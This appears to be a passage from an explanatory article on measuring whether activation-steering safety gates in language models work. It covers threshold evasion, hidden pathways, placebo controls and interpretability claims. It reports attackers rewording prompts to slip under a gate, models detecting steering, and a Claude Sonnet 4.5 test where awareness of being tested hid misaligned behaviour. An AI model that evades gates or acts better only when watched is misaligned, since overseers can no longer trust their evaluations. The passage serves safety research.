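Suppose 100 prompts would naturally fall just below the threshold and 100 just above. Without steering, 40% of each group would lead to harm, and steering halves that rate. Attackers then reword 40 of the upper prompts to get under the threshold, and 30 of those 40 lead to harm.

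| | Just below | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 140 | 60 |
| Harmful replies | 70 | 5 |
| Harm rate | 50% | 8.3% |

The jump is now 42 points instead of 20. The gate looks twice as effective because attackers have learned to evade it.

Such behaviour can make cases pile up on one side of the threshold, which is known as bunching. The economist Justin McCrary's test checks whether the density of scores jumps at the threshold. A simpler test counts the cases on each side of the threshold within a narrow window. If each case were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least as uneven as 140 to 60 would occur less than once in ten million.

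Passing the test doesn't prove the comparison is valid, because equal numbers of different kinds of prompts could move in each direction. An analyst can also check whether prompts on either side of the threshold differ in features that steering can't have affected, such as the length of the prompt or the age of the account, or repeat the estimate without the prompts closest to the threshold. The best protection is probably to analyse only each user's first attempt at a request, before they can learn from a refusal where the threshold is.

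### Crossing the threshold more than once

A conversation may come close to the threshold at several turns, and steering at one turn can change the scores at later ones. One solution is to use only the first turn that comes close to the threshold, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did with comments. Conversations that just missed the threshold at that turn may still cross it later. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) explains that the jump in outcomes at the first turn therefore measures an "intent-to-treat" effect, which includes the effects of any later treatment that the first one causes or prevents.

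In the earlier two-turn example, steering a flagged first turn lowers harm from 25% to 16% when the gate is on at both turns. If borderline turns behaved like other flagged turns, a first-turn analysis would yield this 9-point effect.

Ghosh and Wager use every turn near the threshold and ask what would happen if the threshold moved slightly. Their method has three steps:

1. For each turn near the threshold, add up the outcomes from that turn to the end, and count the treatments over the same period.
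2. Fit lines on both sides of the threshold to estimate the jump in each total.
3. Divide the jump in outcomes by the jump in treatments.

In the two-turn example, steering a borderline first turn adds only 0.7 uses of steering on average, because it lowers the chance of steering the second turn from 50% to 20%. The 9-point effect is therefore about 13 points of harm prevented per extra use. The full method would combine this with the results from borderline second turns.

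Ghosh and Wager tested the method on simulated data with 12 periods. With all periods weighted equally, the long-run effect was about 4.3 per extra treatment, while the immediate effect was 1. Ordinary regression discontinuity estimated the immediate effect, and its 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the long-run one. Their method's intervals contained it 93% to 97% of the time. Using only the first period usually worked too, but gave intervals roughly five to six times as wide. In a diabetes simulator, insulin before a meal barely changed the risk score from the next glucose reading but had a clear benefit later, which the ordinary analysis missed.

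### Rules for when to start

As Lee and colleagues describe it, CAST keeps steering once its condition is met, so it is a rule for when to start treatment. Medicine has similar rules, such as starting HIV drugs the first time a health marker falls below some level $q$ and then continuing them. *Causal comparative effectiveness analysis of dynamic continuous-time treatment initiation rules* (2019) compares values of $q$ by checking which rules each patient's history is consistent with. A patient who was untreated when the marker was at 400 and started treatment when it was at 320 followed every rule with $q$ above 320 and up to 400, so one record can help evaluate many rules.

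This works because doctors start treatment at different levels. A gate with a fixed threshold always intervenes at the same level, but an operator could add variation by drawing a threshold at random for each conversation, for example between 0.4 and 0.6. The operator could then use the records to compare all the thresholds in that range, and every conversation would still have a gate.

A related question is when an automatic rule should take over from people. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, study rules that leave decisions to a doctor until switching to an algorithm becomes better for that patient. The best such rule does at least as well on average as the doctor or the algorithm alone, because using either one throughout is also a rule of this kind. It can do better because doctors notice things that are missing from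 the data, and their choices reveal some of that information.

A trust-and-safety team could use the same approach to decide when to hand a conversation over to a gate, since the team may know things that the score doesn't capture. This advantage is absent when replacing an old fixed gate, because the old gate's decisions contain no information beyond its score. The operator would also need to record what the team would have done in each conversation. Laurendeau and colleagues' main example is a trial of back pain treatments with 630 patients. It didn't record the doctors' own recommendations, so the best time to switch can't be identified from its data alone.

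## Does a change in behaviour show how the model works?

Suppose a randomised trial finds that a "refusal" vector halves the rate of harmful replies. The trial supports the claim that the vector changes behaviour, but not the claim that it carries the model's own concept of refusal. The vector could reduce harmful replies without being what the model normally uses to refuse, just as aspirin relieves headaches even though a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them.

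Behaviour alone can't settle the claim about the concept, because many different vectors can have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests on two models and five traits. The tests altered the vectors in perpendicular directions, extracted them by other methods and varied the prompts, but none of this identified a single correct direction, even though the vectors reliably changed behaviour.

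A vector that acts by an unusual route may stop working, or do something unexpected, on prompts the trial didn't cover. So how a vector works can matter even to an operator who only wants fewer harmful replies.

### Pushing a model into unnatural states

Steering can shift a model's activations far more than the model does by itself. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models ten examples of a task, such as translating English into Spanish, but shuffled the answers among the examples. Adding a vector built from correctly matched examples restored much of the right behaviour. In Qwen, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the activations for shuffled and correct prompts; in Llama, it was 26 times as long.

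At the natural length, the vector did very little. Copying the real activation from a correct prompt into one layer also had less than 2% of the effect of copying it into that layer and every later one. So the successful vector did not recreate the model's usual state at that layer. Shih and colleagues chose tasks and settings where steering worked well, so these lengths may not be typical.

One experiment gives stronger evidence about mechanism. Researchers trained models to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. When they changed the internal value of a written state, but not the visible text, the model applied the next move to the edited value 80% or 91% of the time, depending on the version of the task. Random edits of the same kind had this effect about 2% of the time. The test works because the task, unlike refusal or harmfulness, has a known rule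 for what should happen next.

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call an edited activation divergent if it lies outside the range that the model produces naturally. They found divergence with three common editing methods, including adding the average difference between two classes, which is how steering vectors are usually made. Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates pathways that natural inputs don't.

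One of their constructed examples is small enough to check by hand. An activation of four numbers feeds three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network outputs class A if any unit is active and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, and the steering vector is the average activation for A minus the average for B.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
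|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B plus the vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B plus the vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The vector changes the class of both B activations from B to A, but through different units. The first changes only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. The second changes through unit 1, the unit that a natural A uses. A researcher who looked only at the final class would treat the two changes as equally successful.

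Such an edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class and a signal from the context. When the signal is weak, the network still classifies the first edited activation as A. A signal of 0.9 moves it to the third class, but the same signal doesn't do this without the edit. A gate could similarly pass every test and then cause unwanted behaviour in a kind of conversation that the tests didn't cover.

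Capping can still produce abnormal activations, even though it raises the projection only to a value that is common in ordinary replies, because a combination of normal values can be abnormal. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates in this way will eventually produce a point outside the natural region for almost any shape. A cap does something similar, because it changes the projection and leaves the rest of the activation as it was.

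### Detecting a hidden pathway

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which edits work for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts but could become active after an edit. The edits were meant to change simple decisions, such as whether the next word should be "he" or "she". Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see which successful edits had depended on them.

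On the he-or-she task, a large distance between the edited activation and natural ones was not a reliable sign that a success depended on a planted pathway. Given one success that did and one that didn't, two distance measures identified the one that did only 21% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The edited activations in successes that used planted pathways tended to be closer to natural ones, perhaps because a planted pathway allows a small edit to change the model's decision.

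Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, examines what happens in later layers:

1. Record the range of each later neuron in natural runs that give the same answer.
2. Run the edited model again, forcing each of those neurons to stay within its range.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears.

This test was right 82% to 100% of the time when the pathway drove individual neurons outside their usual range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unnatural, accuracy fell to 39% to 70% on the three larger models. A version that also checks combinations reached 73% to 85% in five of the six cases on those models, but only 48% in the sixth, so this kind of pathway remains hard to detect.

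The results for unmodified models are fairly reassuring. At most 0.2% of the successful edits that added an average difference between classes depended on out-of-range activity. But the same check detected no more than 2.6% of the planted pathways that kept every neuron in range, so it could easily miss natural pathways of that kind. The decisions tested were also much simpler than writing a long reply.

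Edits found by training deserve more suspicion, because training rewards whatever produces the right answer, including a shortcut. When Liu and Chen trained an edit on a model with planted pathways of the detectable kinds, 81% to 100% of the edit's successes on the he-or-she task went mainly through those pathways.

Liu and Chen accept that such shortcuts may not matter if the claim is only that an edit can control behaviour. That is often the only claim made for a safety gate, but the operator should still test the gate in varied contexts.

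### One name, many treatments

The consistency assumption is at risk here because "steering toward refusal" can refer to vectors that differ in strength, layer and direction. Even vectors for the same concept can point in quite different directions, depending on how they are extracted. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) compared several extraction methods and found that vectors from logistic regression had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with those from average differences, but vectors from principal component analysis had a similarity of only 0.29.

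Careful logging solves this for one vector, but the estimate applies to "refusal steering" in general only if tests show that the other versions behave alike.

Even a single vector changes more than the behaviour it is named after. SteerScope and PatchBench measured some of the resulting damage, and Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) mapped side effects more broadly in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. In three models, they steered each of the 47 to 52 behaviours that they could steer reliably, one at a time, and scored the effects on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant. The median significant side effect changed a judge's score by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007.

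The effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

Researchers therefore can't predict side effects just by checking whether vectors A and B are similar. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it gives the same prediction for A's effect on B as for B's effect on A. In Ong and colleagues' data, the best measure of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation. A method that estimates how a vector changes as it passes through later layers did better, correctly predicting the sign of 68% to 78% of the side effects it flagged as large.

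These side effects make it harder to explain why a gate works. If a refusal vector also makes replies shorter, harm may fall because the model refuses or because it gives less detail. A gate confines the side effects to flagged prompts, but either explanation could still be true for those prompts.

### Can the model tell that it is being steered?

Drug trials try to keep patients from knowing which treatment they received, because knowing could affect how they feel or behave. Some language models can detect steering, and detecting it could similarly affect their behaviour.

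In the basic experiment described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told a model that they might inject a "thought" into its activations, then did so in only some trials. The model sometimes reported the injection immediately, before its own text could have revealed it. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

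How well a model detects injected concepts depends heavily on the prompt and on training. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denied that anyone had injected a concept. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Rivera and Africa trained seven models to report injections. Before training, the models detected at most 8% of injections. Afterwards, they detected 43% to 95.5% of injections of new concepts, with no false alarms on unsteered inputs in the main test.

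The trained models mostly recognised particular directions. Detection stayed high for vectors similar to those used in training, but fell to 9% or less for vectors with a similarity below 0.3. Gemma 2 9B detected almost no injections at strengths below 1, but over 90% at strength 2. Most injected concepts were things like "London", so these rates may not apply to a refusal vector.

Noticing the steering didn't help the models resist it. When Rivera and Africa steered models toward wrong answers, the versions trained to notice steering gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. The training itself may be responsible, because it also weakened safety in other ways. Even without steering, one model's rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23%.

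If a model detects that it is being steered, this doesn't invalidate an operator's trial, provided the trial uses the same model and gate that the operator plans to use. Any reaction to being steered is then part of the gate's real effect. Detection matters more if the model treats steering as a sign that it is being tested and therefore behaves better. A laboratory result might then not carry over to ordinary use, where fewer other signs suggest a test.

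### Placebos and sham gates

A random vector of the same length as the intervention vector can serve as a placebo. Both disturb the activation by the same amount, so any difference in their effects must come from their directions.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small steering module to make a 2.6-billion-parameter model answer more questions correctly. The reward rose during training, but on 12 new tasks the module did no better than a random direction of the same size. Without this comparison, the rising reward could have been mistaken for success. However, twelve tasks are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

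Random directions may be too easy a comparison. Shih and colleagues found that Llama responded selectively to the task vector, while Qwen also responded to several other structured directions of the same length. A vector for an unrelated task is therefore a useful second placebo. It may also be harder than random noise for the model to distinguish from the real treatment, since one of Rivera and Africa's trained models correctly dismissed random noise 94% of the time.

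A **sham gate** tests the condition rather than the vector by steering at random at the same rate, as in the earlier baseline. One way to build a sham for a token-level gate is to record where the gate fired in one conversation and steer at the same positions in another. This also preserves runs of consecutive steered tokens.

The two controls work best together. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, the harm rate is 6.9% without steering, and applying the real vector to any prompt halves its risk. Suppose a random vector also lowers that risk by a tenth, just by disrupting the reply.

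| | Real vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Real gate | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Sham gate | 6.5% | 6.8% |

The real gate and vector together prevent 2.4 points of harm. A random vector would prevent about 0.5 of those points, so the chosen direction contributes the remaining 1.9. The first column repeats the earlier comparison with random steering, where choosing the right prompts contributed 2.0 points. The 1.9 and 2.0 shouldn't be added because they overlap: the vector helps more when the gate picks the right prompts.

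Researchers should also test the direction used to read a state separately from the one used to change it, because a direction that predicts an outcome may not control it. In Kirin's model, a classifier that read activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 76% of the time on a logic task, compared with 52% for the model's confidence in its tokens. Yet none of seven ways of choosing a steering direction, several of them based on such classifiers, consistently improved the answers.

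The best place to read a behaviour may also differ from the best place to change it. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing which attention heads to steer; these are the components that move information between tokens. One method chose heads where altering the activity changed the probability of the desired reply, and another chose heads from which a classifier could read the behaviour. When the researchers used average differences to make Qwen 14B refuse, the first method succeeded 46% of the time, the second 20%, and randomly chosen heads 25%. On OLMo 13B, however, the classifier's heads did slightly better than the first method's, at 58% against 55%. Classifier results can therefore sometimes help researchers choose which heads to steer, but they still need to test whether steering those heads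 changes the behaviour.

This matters most for capping, which uses the same direction to read and to push, so researchers should compare its push with a placebo.

### Does safety require knowing the mechanism?

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers should specify the quantity they are estimating and the assumptions that connect it to the evidence. In their view, successful steering with a vector identifies a "control handle". Researchers need more evidence to claim that the model represents the corresponding concept, such as evidence that the vector works on different kinds of prompts and combines properly with the model's other computations.

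One review examined 186 claims in 50 papers about model internals and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked at ten papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. They propose that authors state their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

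Stating assumptions is useful in practice because success on one set of prompts may not carry over to another, and a developer can use them to decide what to check. Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can separate them without further assumptions. The prompts used to fit CAST have a similar weakness, which may explain its failure on the mathematics problems.

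Some work tries to meet this demand by treating steering as **mediation**. A mediator is a variable that carries a cause's effect to an outcome. *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation* (Doan, Le and Nguyen, 2026) assumes that only some coordinates of an activation carry a given behaviour, and trains a mask to find them. Steering 10% to 30% of the coordinates kept 97% to 100% of the full vector's effect in most tests. This shows that steering those coordinates is enough to change the behaviour, but not that the model normally uses them to produce it.

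Doan and colleagues also list the conditions that their causal formula needs, so readers can check them. One is positivity, which fails here, as it did for capping, because the input completely determines the natural activation. This failure matters little in practice, because researchers can add the vector and observe the result without the formula.

Splitting an effect between pathways is harder. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) analyses why steering changes how often a model declines to answer, separating changes in the model's confidence from changes in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The researchers control the steering strength, but they don't directly control the resulting confidence. If a question's difficulty affects both confidence and the decision, it can bias the split unless the analysis accounts for it, much as hidden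 intent biased the comparison in the two-turn example.

The opposing view is that safety research should be judged by whether it solves useful problems. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. They now measure progress with proxy tasks, testable problems chosen because success on them would be a sign of progress toward the real goal. They say their earlier work on one popular method moved slowly because they relied on technical measures of quality instead. They had also expected an easily interpreted classifier to work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't.

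Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on the proxy but fail on the real goal. This is a fair objection to a narrow benchmark, but it has less force against a randomised trial on the operator's own traffic, which measures the real goal directly. The trial's result holds as long as the traffic and the model stay much the same, even if nobody understands the vector. Assumptions about mechanism matter more when attackers adapt, the gate moves to a new setting, or the harm is too rare to measure.

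A steering vector's effects inside the model also matter when researchers use steering to measure a model instead of controlling it. Nanda and colleagues' main example is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at first showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. If the vector removed the model's awareness without itself causing bad behaviour, this is strong evidence that the original test was unreliable. Even someone who cares only about behaviour therefore needs to know what the vector does inside the model to interpret the 8% figure.
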